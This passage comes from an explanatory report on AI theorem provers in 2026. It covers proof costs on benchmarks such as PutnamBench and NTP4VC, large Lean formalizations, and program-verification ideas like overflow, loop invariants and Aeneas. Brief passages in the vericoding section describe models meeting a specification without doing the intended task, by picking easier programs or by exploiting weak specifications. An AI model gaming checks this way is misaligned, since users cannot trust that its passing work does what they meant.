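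Ganguly and colleagues plotted the time and cost of the NTP4VC tasks that EasyProver resolved, with separate curves for 588 proofs and nine refutations. They left out the three unresolved tasks, but EUREKA's results on the same benchmark suggest that even so few can add noticeably to the total cost. EUREKA resolved 594 of the 600 tasks at an average of 8.5 cents each. Judging by its total spending, the other six cost well over a dollar each and together made up about a seventh of that total.

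The omission would matter far more on harder tasks. EasyProver also attempted 1,997 statements about translated Rust programs, with a limit of 30 minutes each, and left 943 unresolved. If all 943 searches ran to the limit, they took about 470 hours of search time.

*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) compares sets of tools that let a model work with a proof assistant. For its Lean experiments, it averages costs only over the problems that the model solved with all three sets, which excludes every failure and most of the hard problems. By this measure, the new tools were cheaper than an existing set in one run, at 11 cents per problem instead of 14, but the model solved only 35% of the 60 problems with them, compared with 43% using the existing set.

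Knowing when to abandon a proof attempt can save a lot of computation. With a budget of ten cents per entry, EUREKA proved 84% of NTP4VC and 86% of VERINA. The same budget was enough for 64% of PutnamBench, where the most expensive 1% of successful searches cost at least 18 times the median. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) tests an agent that stops unpromising attempts early. It solved 43.7% of the problems, compared with 44.0% under a fixed step limit, and used 29% less computation. Such an agent will sometimes abandon a theorem it could have proved, so the right limit depends on what the proof is worth.

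### Prices from other provers

Most published prices for AI proofs are for PutnamBench problems. They range from a few cents to hundreds of dollars each, but they measure different things.

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, tested how much a simple system could do. Their prover, AxProverBase, repairs whole proofs as Baldur did, for up to 50 rounds. It uses a general-purpose model that keeps notes on its attempts. With Claude Opus 4.5, it proved 54.7% of the problems in PutnamBench at an average cost of $12.60 per problem, including failures. It used 4.2 million tokens per problem, whereas Hilbert needed 1,880 million for a similar result.

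Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model trained specially for Lean proved 587 of the 672 problems at about $4 per problem. If the $4 covers every problem attempted, each proof cost about $4.60 on average.

The table combines these figures with others that Ganguly and colleagues collected for their comparison with EUREKA.

| System | PutnamBench proved | Reported cost per problem | Basis of the figure |
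|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 86.5% | $300 or more | Mistral AI's estimate |
| Hilbert | 68.8% | $244 | estimate by the developers of Goedel-Architect |
| Aleph Prover | 100% | $74 | PutnamBench leaderboard |
| AxProverBase | 54.7% | $12.60 | average over several benchmarks |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 87.4% | about $4 | developer's figure |
| Forall | 100% | $3.52 | PutnamBench leaderboard |
| Goedel-Architect | 75.6% | $0.44 | developers' figure, without informal hints |
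| NEAR AI | 100% | $0.17 | DeepSeek's earlier prices |
| EUREKA | 99.7% | $0.17 | DeepSeek's prices in November 2026 |

The estimate of $300 per problem for Seed-Prover 1.5 is based on its limit of ten days on one H20 chip for each problem. This comes to $1.25 per hour if a problem takes the full ten days. Problems that the system solved sooner would have cost less.

Requena and colleagues averaged AxProverBase's cost of $12.60 per problem over PutnamBench and several collections of research-level algebra and category theory, so it is not the cost for PutnamBench alone, although comparisons often list it that way. If the PutnamBench average were also $12.60 per problem, each proof found there would have cost about $23.

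NEAR AI's system would cost 49 cents at the DeepSeek rates used for EUREKA. The two systems' reported costs look the same because NEAR AI calculated its figure before those rates changed. NEAR AI also corrected two of the benchmark's statements, which helps explain why its system proved everything.

None of these prices includes training. EUREKA, EasyProver and AxProverBase use general-purpose models that others trained, while Mistral AI and ByteDance trained theirs specifically for Lean. Training data can be cheap. The Dafny developers spent $10 on AI-generated example programs, not counting the cost of the training itself. Adding these to their existing training data raised the share of test programs that a small model could help verify from 20.5% to 50.6%, though they tested it on only 83 programs.

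Despite these differences, the price gap is large enough that the overall conclusion is fairly safe. By late 2026, a proof of a competition problem or of a small program's correctness could cost less than a dollar in tokens, including failed attempts, which is a tiny fraction of what a specialist's time would cost. Comparing these costs with seL4's is unfair, though, because the benchmarks supply the formal specifications, and the seL4 team had to write theirs. The benchmark tasks are also mostly separate, while the parts of a microkernel depend on each other.

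### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

The largest AI proofs of 2026 come from mathematics. In August, Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, so the task was to put known mathematics into a form Lean could check. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of Lean and six billion output tokens.

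Anthropic published no dollar cost. At an assumed price of $50 per million output tokens, the output would cost $300,000. That is about 200,000 output tokens, or $10, for each of the proof's 29,511 theorems. Input tokens would add to the cost, but a company running its own model pays less than the list price.

The 11 days also exclude several earlier attempts, which failed because the agents lost track of the project but contributed about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which and lets agents search for results they can reuse. Before working on a statement, agents usually had others check that it was true. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, published by Anthropic, reports that these checks caught several false statements early.

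During the run, people only wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. But the agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from earlier projects, including one at Imperial College London. Mathlib and those files took years of human work, which token counts don't include.

Even the agents doing the work found it hard to predict how long it would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, a major part of the proof, but they finished it that evening.

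Axiom Math's project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups was larger and involved more people. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credit 31 people. If all 31 had worked all 24 days, the total would be 744 person-days, or about three working years. The true figure could be lower, because some may have contributed only briefly, or higher, because the team also had to prepare a plan for the agents.

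Smaller projects need far less. Anthropic researchers had agents formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

A finished proof can create more work for the people who want to use it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a sphere packing project that other mathematicians had started and the company Math, Inc. completed using AI. The original team found that cleaning up the AI-written code was more trouble than starting again, so they discarded it and continued their own version, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value, and they warn against spending millions of dollars on libraries that nobody uses.

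Ugly proofs are less of a problem for software than for mathematics. Mathematicians already believed Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of it is useful mainly as something to build on. With a new program, people mainly want to know whether it is correct, and an ugly proof shows that as well as an elegant one. The ugliness adds work if someone later has to repair the proof by hand.

### Falling prices and harder targets

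In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of proofs seems to have fallen even faster. Between Seed-Prover 1.5 in December 2025 and EUREKA in November 2026, the cost per PutnamBench problem fell more than 170-fold, even if the $300 estimate for Seed-Prover 1.5 is ten times too high. EUREKA also proved more of the problems.

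Proof costs have fallen partly because of lower token prices and partly because of better use of the models. Token prices do not always fall, though, and NEAR AI's cost rose at DeepSeek's newer rates. Requena and colleagues found that letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason for longer before each attempt gave the same improvement as doubling the number of attempts, at much lower cost. Having the model keep its own notes, instead of rereading its last five attempts, raised the number of theorems proved by 7% and cut the total cost by 20%. In the Rocq experiments from *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, better tools raised a small model's success rate from 17% to 48%, while the reported cost per problem fell from 6 cents to 3. Reusing lemmas also lowers the cost of later theorems.

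The fall in price applies to results that AI systems can already achieve. Searches for proofs of harder theorems take longer and fail more often, so attempting them can cancel the saving. If token prices fall 13-fold and a team moves on to theorems that need 13 times as many tokens, it spends as much as before.

Mistral AI measured how many PutnamBench problems Leanstral 1.5 could prove at different token limits. With a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt and eight attempts per problem, it proved 44. Raising the limit to 200,000 tokens brought the total to 244, and a million brought it to 493. Going from one million to four million added only 94 more. A proof about the running time of operations on AVL trees, a standard data structure, took 2.7 million tokens.

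Missing libraries also raise the cost. EUREKA proved 97% of the StochBench problems that used existing definitions, but only 72% of those about objects that Mathlib does not yet define. Verifying practical software often involves the same difficulty, because somebody must first describe the file system, network or other component the program uses.

Lower token prices do not reduce the cost of human time. Suppose a proof costs 10 cents in tokens, and an engineer paid $90 an hour spends ten minutes reading the theorem to check that it is the one they meant to prove. The total is $15.10, and a 13-fold fall in token prices would reduce it only to about $15.01.

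## How proving a program differs from proving a theorem

Mathematical objects such as the natural numbers never change and have no upper limit. A program keeps its numbers in a fixed amount of memory, changes them as it runs, and can crash or run forever. A proof about the program must account for all of this, even when the idea behind the program is simple.

Binary search is a good example. It finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. If the part still to search runs from position `lo` to position `hi`, the middle is (lo + hi)/2, rounded down. Lean needs one tactic to prove that this midpoint lies between the two ends:

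```lean
theorem mid_between (lo hi : Nat) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ (lo + hi) / 2 ∧ (lo + hi) / 2 ≤ hi := by
  omega
```

### Overflow

As with `twice`, the theorem holds for natural numbers but can fail for unsigned 32-bit integers, which stop at 2³² − 1. If `lo` and `hi` are both 2³¹, their sum is 2³², one too large to fit. In C the sum wraps to 0, so the midpoint is 0 instead of 2³¹.

Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and tested it in his book *Programming Pearls*, yet the program contained this bug for two decades. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years before it broke someone's program. In Java, whose integers are signed, the sum overflows at 2³¹ and becomes negative. The overflow requires an array of about a billion elements, which was unthinkable when Bentley wrote the book.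 His reasoning about the average of two integers was right, but his model of the program had no largest integer.

An overflow can also keep a program from finishing. Suppose a C program uses unsigned 32-bit positions to search an array of 3 billion elements for a value larger than all of them. The search should move `lo` up until it reaches `hi`, and then stop. The midpoint is half of a 32-bit number, so it is always less than 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion. As a result, `lo` never reaches 3 billion and the search runs forever.

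### Preconditions and postconditions

The usual repair is to compute lo + (hi − lo)/2. It has the precondition lo ≤ hi. Its postcondition, the property that must hold when the function returns, is that the result equals the mathematical value of (lo + hi)/2, rounded down. Proving this takes three steps:

1. The subtraction hi − lo does not go below zero, because lo ≤ hi.
2. The final sum fits in 32 bits, because it is at most lo + (hi − lo), which is `hi`.
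3. The two formulas give the same number.

The repaired formula also fails without the precondition lo ≤ hi. With lo = 1 and hi = 0, the subtraction wraps around to 2³² − 1, and the formula returns 2³¹ as the midpoint. The repair removes the overflow, but every caller now has to ensure that lo ≤ hi. A proof about the caller can then use the postcondition without reference to the function's code.

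### Loop invariants and termination

A loop can run any number of times, so a proof cannot follow each pass separately. It uses an invariant, a property that holds before and after every pass. Here is the whole search in Dafny, with the invariant written into the code:

```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
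  ensures 0 <= r ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < key
    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < a.Length ==> key < a[i]
  {
    var mid := lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if key < a[mid] { hi := mid; }
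    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array is sorted, and the `ensures` lines are the postconditions. In this version, `hi` is the first position after the part still to be searched. The invariant has three parts: `lo` never exceeds `hi` and both stay within the array, every element before `lo` is smaller than the key, and every element from `hi` onward is larger.

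The invariant holds at the start, because there is nothing before position 0 or after the end. Each pass preserves it. If the middle element is smaller than the key, so is everything before it, and `lo` can move to `mid + 1`. The case where the middle element is larger is similar. When the loop ends without finding the key, `lo` equals `hi`, so every element is either smaller or larger than the key and the answer −1 is correct.

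The invariant also shows that each operation is safe. Inside the loop, `lo` is less than `hi`, which satisfies the midpoint's precondition. The midpoint is less than `hi`, so `a[mid]` exists and `mid + 1` cannot overflow.

Proving that the loop terminates requires a separate argument. This usually relies on a measure, a whole number that gets smaller on every pass and cannot go below zero. Here the measure is `hi - lo`. If a programmer wrote `lo := mid` instead of `lo := mid + 1`, the invariant would still hold, but a search with lo = 4 and hi = 5 could compute mid = 4 forever. Checking only the invariant would not catch this bug.

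Finding an invariant is often the hardest part of the proof, for the same reason that `revAcc` needed a more general theorem. The postcondition describes only the state when the loop ends, while the invariant has to describe the state at every iteration.

### How Aeneas translates Rust into Lean

Dafny programs carry their specifications with them, while Aeneas leaves the Rust code as it is and the specifications go into Lean. The repaired midpoint becomes:

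```lean
def midpoint (lo hi : U32) : Result U32 := do
  let d ← hi - lo
  let half ← d / 2#u32
  lo + half
```

Each arrow marks a step that can fail, and if one step fails, the whole function fails. According to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), a `Result` has three forms: `ok` with a value, `fail` for a panic (Rust's controlled crash), and `div` for a computation that never ends.

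Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, used this method on parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. In their notation, the midpoint's specification is:

```lean
theorem midpoint.spec (lo hi : U32) (h : lo.val ≤ hi.val) :
    midpoint lo hi {| r => r.val = (lo.val + hi.val) / 2 |}
```

Here `.val` turns a 32-bit number into a natural number. The part in braces requires the function to finish without failing and to return the right value. The theorem is false for the faulty version, so it has no proof. That version starts by adding `lo` and `hi`, which returns `fail` when both are 2³¹.

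Aeneas splits each loop into a body, which makes one pass, and a driver, which repeats it. In slightly simplified form, with `read` standing for an array access that fails outside the array, the search loop becomes:

```lean
def search_loop.body (a : Slice I64) (key : I64) (lo hi : U32) :
    Result (ControlFlow (U32 × U32) (Option U32)) := do
  if lo < hi then
    let mid ← midpoint lo hi
    let x ← read a mid
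    if x < key then
      let lo1 ← mid + 1#u32
      ok (cont (lo1, hi))
    else if key < x then ok (cont (lo, mid))
    else ok (done (some mid))
  else ok (done none)

def search_loop (a : Slice I64) (key : I64) (lo hi : U32) :
    Result (Option U32) :=
  loop (fun (lo1, hi1) => search_loop.body a key lo1 hi1) (lo, hi)
```

The body returns `cont` with the new values of `lo` and `hi`, or `done` with the answer. To prove something about the driver, whoever writes the proof supplies an invariant and a measure, then shows that the body preserves the invariant and decreases the measure whenever it returns `cont`.

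The same technique handles changes to memory. A Rust function can use a mutable reference, written `&mut`, to change its caller's variable. Aeneas turns such a function into one that takes the old value and returns the new one, so a function that adds 1 to the caller's counter becomes a function that returns the counter plus 1. To write to one element of an array, the Lean version gets the current element along with a "backward function", which takes the new element and returns the updated array.

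*Aeneas* (Ho and Protzenko, 2022) covers only Rust programs without unsafe code or interior mutability, a feature for changing data through references that are normally read-only. Code with raw pointers or concurrency has to be modeled by hand. Aeneas also does not support floating-point numbers. *AutoSpec* (2026) extends Aeneas by replacing selected Rust number types with mathematical ones, which suits proofs about numerical algorithms. Replacing the integers in the midpoint calculation this way would repeat Bentley's mistake, because the faulty version would then pass.

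### A proved sorting program and an unproved one

Two programs from Ganguly and colleagues show how much work these details create. One sorts the numbers at even positions in a list in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. It copies the two groups into separate arrays, sorts each, and interleaves them. The theorem states only that the program finishes successfully and returns as many numbers as it received, not that they are in the right order.

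Aeneas turned the 67 lines of Rust into 281 lines of Lean with six loops. EasyProver's proof added another 307 lines and works from the inner loops outward:

1. After the first i positions, the two arrays hold (i + 1)/2 and i/2 numbers, rounded down.
2. Neither sorting loop changes the length of its array. Each swap is two writes, and each write builds a new array whose length the proof has to establish.
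3. The last loop therefore never reads past the end of either array, and it adds exactly one number per position.

The other program is the merge sort that EasyProver failed to resolve. It merges neighboring sorted runs of width 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. Its theorem also requires only a successful result, but the Lean version has eight loops whose positions depend on one another.

One of its steps resembles the midpoint bug. To find where a run ends, the program computes `left + 2 * width` and uses the array's length if that is smaller. The final position is always within the array, but the proof must also show that the sum does not overflow before the comparison. With at most 50,000 numbers, the sum stays below 150,000, so there is no real danger of overflow. The proof still has to establish limits on `left` and `width` and show that they hold throughout the surrounding loops. It must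 also show that the outer loop terminates when its width doubles instead of growing by 1. Each of these facts is easy to see on its own, but it is hard to state invariants for eight loops that all fit together.

Even when the mathematics is short, most of the proof deals with the program. In EasyProver's longest proof, only the last 38 of 1,167 lines contain the target theorem and its own proof. The rest mainly connects the code's arrays and loops to a simpler description.

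### Aliasing and separation logic

Aeneas can treat memory as ordinary values because Rust restricts aliasing, in which two names refer to the same memory location. C has no such restriction:

```c
void set_both(int *a, int *b) { *a = 1; *b = 2; }
```

After `*a = 1; *b = 2;`, the value of `*a` is 2 if `a` and `b` point to the same location, because the second assignment overwrites the first. To show that `*a` is 1, a proof in ordinary logic would need to state that the two pointers differ. With ten pointers, it would need to state this for 45 pairs, since a write through any pointer could change the value at any other.

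Separation logic builds this into its notation. The formula `a ↦ 1` means that location `a` holds 1, and `P ∗ Q` means that P and Q hold of separate parts of memory. The specification of `set_both`, with the precondition and postcondition in braces, is:

`{a ↦ _ ∗ b ↦ _}  set_both(a, b)  {a ↦ 1 ∗ b ↦ 2}`

The star in the precondition already rules out aliasing. The frame rule then lets people reuse the result. If `{P} C {Q}` holds, so does `{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}`, because R describes a separate part of memory that C doesn't change. A proof about two locations therefore remains valid in a program with millions of others.

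Safe Rust's compiler rejects a call that passes the same variable through two mutable references. In Python, if `a` is a list, then after `b = a` both names refer to that list, and appending to `b` also changes `a`. *PastaLean* (2026), which describes a translator from Python to Lean, notes that Python lacks the type and ownership information that Aeneas uses. A translator for Python has to model exceptions, changes to shared objects, and values whose types are known only when the program runs.

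### Concurrency

When threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) share memory, one thread can change a value between any two steps of another. Suppose two threads each increment a counter by reading it, adding 1 and writing the result. If both read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and one addition is lost. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A third thread of the same length raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

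A lock solves the problem by letting only one thread use the counter at a time. In concurrent separation logic, the lock owns the counter and has an invariant. A thread that takes the lock receives the counter and must restore the invariant before releasing it, so each thread can be verified separately. For the two additions, the invariant could be that the counter equals the first thread's contribution plus the second's. These contributions are ghost state, which is tracked in the proof but not recorded by the program.

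The most widely used framework of this kind is Iris, written in Rocq. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that proving a single lemma in Iris can take an expert hours or days. People have used Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library that Aeneas cannot translate, such as `Mutex`, Rust's lock. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 217 lemmas it was given about such types. But experts had already chosen the lemmas and the ghost state in their definitions, and a new concurrent program would need its own lemmas and ghost state.

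### Input from outside

Programs also read files, network messages, clocks and hardware settings, whose values the person writing the proof cannot know in advance. The program model can leave such an input unrestricted, so that the theorem covers every possible value, or include an assumption about its value.

SymCrypt checks which special instructions the processor supports and chooses its code accordingly. Ho and colleagues modeled this check as an unknown function that maps each processor feature to "yes" or "no", so their proofs have to work for either answer. Any function that uses a special instruction requires, as a precondition, that the instruction is available. They assume that the answers stay the same while the program runs.

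Preconditions are harder to guarantee for data from outside the program. Binary search, for example, requires a sorted array. If the array comes from someone else's file, the program can check the order first, but that means reading every element, while the search itself reads at most 32 elements in an array of 3 billion. Skipping the check for speed may be reasonable, but the theorem doesn't cover files that are out of order.

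### Solvers and interactive proofs

Verification tools differ in how they prove these obligations. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, rely mainly on automatic solvers. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and the tool turns them into proof obligations. It sends each one to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. The solver searches for values that would violate the obligation, and if it shows that none exist, the obligation holds. The Dafny search above needs no proof text beyond its annotations, because the solver fills in the steps between them.

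Solvers are very good at finding bugs like the midpoint overflow. The documentation of SBV, a Haskell library that uses SMT solvers, includes the faulty formula as an example, and one command reports the overflow in its 32-bit addition. But a solver can find the overflow only if the model limits the size of its integers. Dafny's `int` type has no upper limit, so Dafny would also accept `(lo + hi) / 2` in the search unless the programmer used a bounded type. Verus checks Rust's own fixed-width integers and would report the possible overflow.

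When a solver fails to prove an obligation, the obligation may be false, an invariant may be too weak, or the solver may have run out of time on a true statement. Statements with "for all" often cause failures because the solver has to guess which values to try. The programmer then adds assertions and helper lemmas until the check passes, but a small change to the code can make it fail again.

In Lean or Rocq, the user writes more of the proof steps. This makes proofs longer, but when a step fails, the user sees a precise goal and can work on it directly. The logic is also more expressive, so people can state and prove things far beyond what a solver handles automatically. Lean has some solver-like tactics too, such as `grind`. Ho and colleagues set `grind` to give up quickly so that the user sees the remaining goal instead of waiting for a long search.

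Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried both styles on the same competitive-programming problems in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. Claude Opus 5.5 proved a program that reverses the digits of an integer correct in about 150 lines of Lean. The proof's invariant is that the two loop variables stay non-negative and that continuing from their current values gives the expected answer. The published Verus proof needed essentially the same invariant, so changing tools changed only the amount of work left after finding it.

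That extra work is no longer a great disadvantage for an AI system. On the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, Opus 5.5 took a median of 6.1 minutes per problem in Verus. Its Lean proofs for 47 of them took a median of 8.8 minutes per theorem, and some problems had more than one theorem. The comparison is rough because the Lean agents had more tools, while the Verus proofs had been public for months and the model may have seen them.

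The results also differ in what people have to trust. Anyone can recheck a finished Lean proof with an independent kernel. A pass from Verus is a solver's result that, as Serbanuta and colleagues note, nobody can check outside Verus, so people have to trust both Verus and its solver.

### Why Mathlib helps less with software

Competition problems are about numbers, polynomials and other objects that Mathlib already defines, along with thousands of theorems about them. Software projects define their own objects. A project might contain this type:

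```lean
inductive Stack where
  | empty : Stack
  | push : Nat → Stack → Stack
```

A data type defined in a program can have the same structure as a list of natural numbers, but Lean treats it as a new type, so none of Mathlib's theorems about lists apply to it. Someone has to prove similar facts again, or define a conversion to lists and prove that it behaves properly. Mathlib may have no equivalent for a compiler's syntax or a network protocol.

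*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence for 500 theorems from 23 Lean software projects. The average theorem relied, directly or indirectly, on 38 definitions and lemmas from other files in its own project and 11 from libraries. Theorems in PutnamBench relied on none from a project. About half of the VeriSoftBench theorems depended on a chain of at least five definitions or lemmas, each building on the one before. A prover has to find the relevant project definitions and lemmas and work out what they mean, because it cannot have learned them from Mathlib.

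This is probably one reason Goedel-Prover-V2, which did well on competition mathematics, solved only about 5% of these theorems. Xin and colleagues did not separate this reason from other possible causes, such as the small number of attempts.

Mathlib is still useful when the software is mathematical. Ho and colleagues used Mathlib's finite fields and polynomials to state what SymCrypt's algorithms should compute. They also proved that a step in one encryption standard is a fast method of multiplying polynomials, as stated in the standard.

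### Shallow and repetitive obligations

Many proofs about programs are far easier than a competition problem. They involve showing that an index is within an array, that a sum fits in 32 bits or that a write leaves an array's length unchanged. One SymCrypt function computes the remainder after division by 3,329 using multiplications, a shift and a subtraction. Ho and colleagues' tactic for stepping through its code left three arithmetic goals, and another tactic proved all three automatically.

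Xin and colleagues found the same pattern in VERINA's small programs. Of Gemini 3 Pro's successful proofs there, 45% began by replacing a function with its definition, and 13% consisted of a single automatic tactic. None of its proofs for the 500 project theorems were that short, partly because the researchers had excluded any theorem that standard automation could prove alone.

The same facts also recur from one program to the next. In *VeriBase*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents collect reusable functions and theorems from 3,835 verified programs. For example, the proof of a program that sorted numbers by their last digit contained the fact that inserting a number into the list only rearranges the elements. The agents generalized this to insertion by any sorting rule. The resulting library has 3,239 theorems, more than half of its contents concern lists, and it cost about $431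 in model fees. It raised the average success rate on three sets of small programs from 63% to 73%.

The same method can supply some of what Mathlib lacks. Zhang and colleagues took a selection of Xin and colleagues' project theorems, removed the human-written supporting lemmas, and had the agents build a replacement library from some of those theorems. The library contained 811 theorems and cost about $19 to build. On 100 theorems that the agents had not used to build it, the average success rate rose from 56% without the supporting lemmas to 77% with the new library. With one of the three models, the new library did almost as well as the original lemmas (81% compared with 84%).

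## How AI provers perform on single functions and whole repositories

Published success rates for AI provers are hard to compare because some tasks leave much more work to the prover than others. For binary search, for example, researchers could supply the finished program with its preconditions and postconditions and ask only for the proof, including the loop invariant. Or they could supply only these conditions and ask for both the program and the proof, a task called vericoding. Vericoding is more work, but it also lets the prover choose the program. A program that checks every element from left to right meets the same specification as binary search and has a simpler invariant, so the prover can choose the slower program to make the proof easier.

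In a repository task, the function belongs to a project with many files. Its specification and proof depend on definitions and lemmas elsewhere in the project, and a change in one place can break proofs in another.

### Proved and resolved tasks

Scores also depend on how researchers count refutations. Some benchmark statements are false, usually because of a mistake in the specification or program. No prover can prove these, but a good one may refute them. A task counts as proved if the prover proves the original statement, and as resolved if the prover either proves or refutes that statement.

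VERINA is a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. According to Ganguly and colleagues, the company Harmonic reported in 2025 that its prover Aristotle had proved 160 of them (84.7%) and resolved 183 (96.8%), which implies that it refuted 23. EUREKA later proved 188 of the 189. Since a statement can't be both proved and refuted, the two evaluations must have used different versions of at least 22 tasks.

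When the program is fixed, a single input that makes it violate the specification is a refutation. In vericoding, a refutation has to show that no program could meet the specification, for example because the specification requires a natural number smaller than 0.

### Single functions from 2025 to late 2026

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, released 12,504 specifications in September of that year: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. One group of tasks is about arithmetic on numbers stored as lists of bits, with the lowest bit first, so that `[1, 1]` stands for 3. In slightly simplified form, a Lean task looks like this:

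```lean
def value : List Nat → Nat
  | []      => 0
  | x :: xs => x + 2 * value xs

def add (a b : List Nat) : List Nat := sorry

theorem add_spec (a b : List Nat) (ha : bits a) (hb : bits b) :
    bits (add a b) ∧ value (add a b) = value a + value b := by
  sorry
```

Here `bits a` means that every element of `a` is 0 or 1. The model has to replace both placeholders, first with a program for `add` and then with a proof. It could meet the specification by using `value` to turn both lists into ordinary numbers, adding those and converting the sum back, but that would defeat the purpose of the exercise. In Dafny and Verus, the researchers partly prevented this by marking such functions as usable only in specifications and proofs.

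Bursuc and colleagues tested nine general-purpose models, mostly with five attempts per task. At least one model solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9% in Verus (GPT-5) and 17.9% in Lean (GPT-5). These rates cover only about 6,900 of the 12,504 tasks, because the researchers dropped tasks that failed their quality checks and reported about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications separately.

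Some of the successes also met the specification as written but not the task it was meant to describe. When the team inspected a sample of solved tasks by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from another language.

Models already did much better when they only had to prove existing code correct. On DafnyBench, an older collection of 782 programs, the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

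The three languages' success rates can't be compared fairly, because each language had a somewhat different set of tasks. *AlgoVeri*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, removed this problem in early 2026 by specifying 77 classical algorithms with identical requirements in all three languages. The languages still ranked in the same order, with frontier models succeeding on 40.3% of the algorithms in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Zhao and colleagues attribute Dafny's lead to its solver and its high-level view of data. In Verus the models also had to deal with memory, and in Lean they had to write out the proofs. Letting Gemini 3 repair its answers tripled its success rate in Dafny, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS soon stopped improving.

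Lean's disadvantage did not last. By November, EUREKA had solved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, writing both the programs and the proofs. The table lists, in chronological order, other results that Ganguly and colleagues collected.

| System | Date | VERINA | AlgoVeri | NTP4VC | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in VERINA's original tests | 2025 | 4.9% | – | – | proved |
| Aristotle | 2025 | 84.7% | – | – | proved |
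| Best prover in NTP4VC's original tests | early 2026 | – | – | 3.0% | proved |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | spring 2026 | 68.8% | 62.3% | – | proved |
| EasyProver | October 2026 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | resolved |

Results improved most on NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof obligations from real software. In early 2026, specialized provers proved between 2% and 3% of them, and general-purpose models proved less than 2%. In October, EasyProver resolved 597, proving 588 and refuting nine. Part of the improvement comes from using more computation, since the earlier provers had at most eight attempts per task and a single EasyProver run can involve hundreds of agents.

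EUREKA also refuted nine NTP4VC obligations, probably the same ones. If so, at most 591 can be proved, and EasyProver proved all but three of those. An obligation may be false because the software has a bug, because an invariant in the annotations is too weak, or because the translation into Lean is wrong.

The software behind these obligations already had a specification and invariants, so the provers did not have to supply them. The results show that AI systems can now do nearly all of the proof work that remains once those are in place.

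### AEGIS and translated Rust programs

Once a prover gets nearly everything right, a benchmark cannot show further progress. Ganguly and colleagues therefore built a harder test, AEGIS, which generates its own tasks:

1. A coding agent writes Rust solutions to puzzles from LeetCode, a website for programming practice.
2. Aeneas translates each solution into Lean. AEGIS keeps a program only if it passes its tests in Rust and the Lean version gives the same outputs. Of 2,356 puzzles, 2,045 got through.
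3. A specification agent reads the puzzle, the Lean program and some sample inputs and outputs, then writes theorem statements about the program. Some concern the correct answer, while others require only that the program finishes, that its output has the right length or that it handles an edge case properly. The researchers also request some false statements, such as claims with a missing precondition.
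4. AEGIS removes duplicates, trivial statements and statements that Lean cannot elaborate.
5. A testing tool called Plausible can try sample inputs to catch false statements before the proof search starts.

A different agent attempts the proofs, so the prover cannot choose easier statements for itself.

The process produced 11,533 candidate specifications. Ganguly and colleagues sampled 2,000 of them, covering 1,257 programs and excluding any that were deliberately false or that Plausible had refuted. EasyProver proved 1,054 of the sampled specifications (52.7%), with 30 minutes allowed for each.

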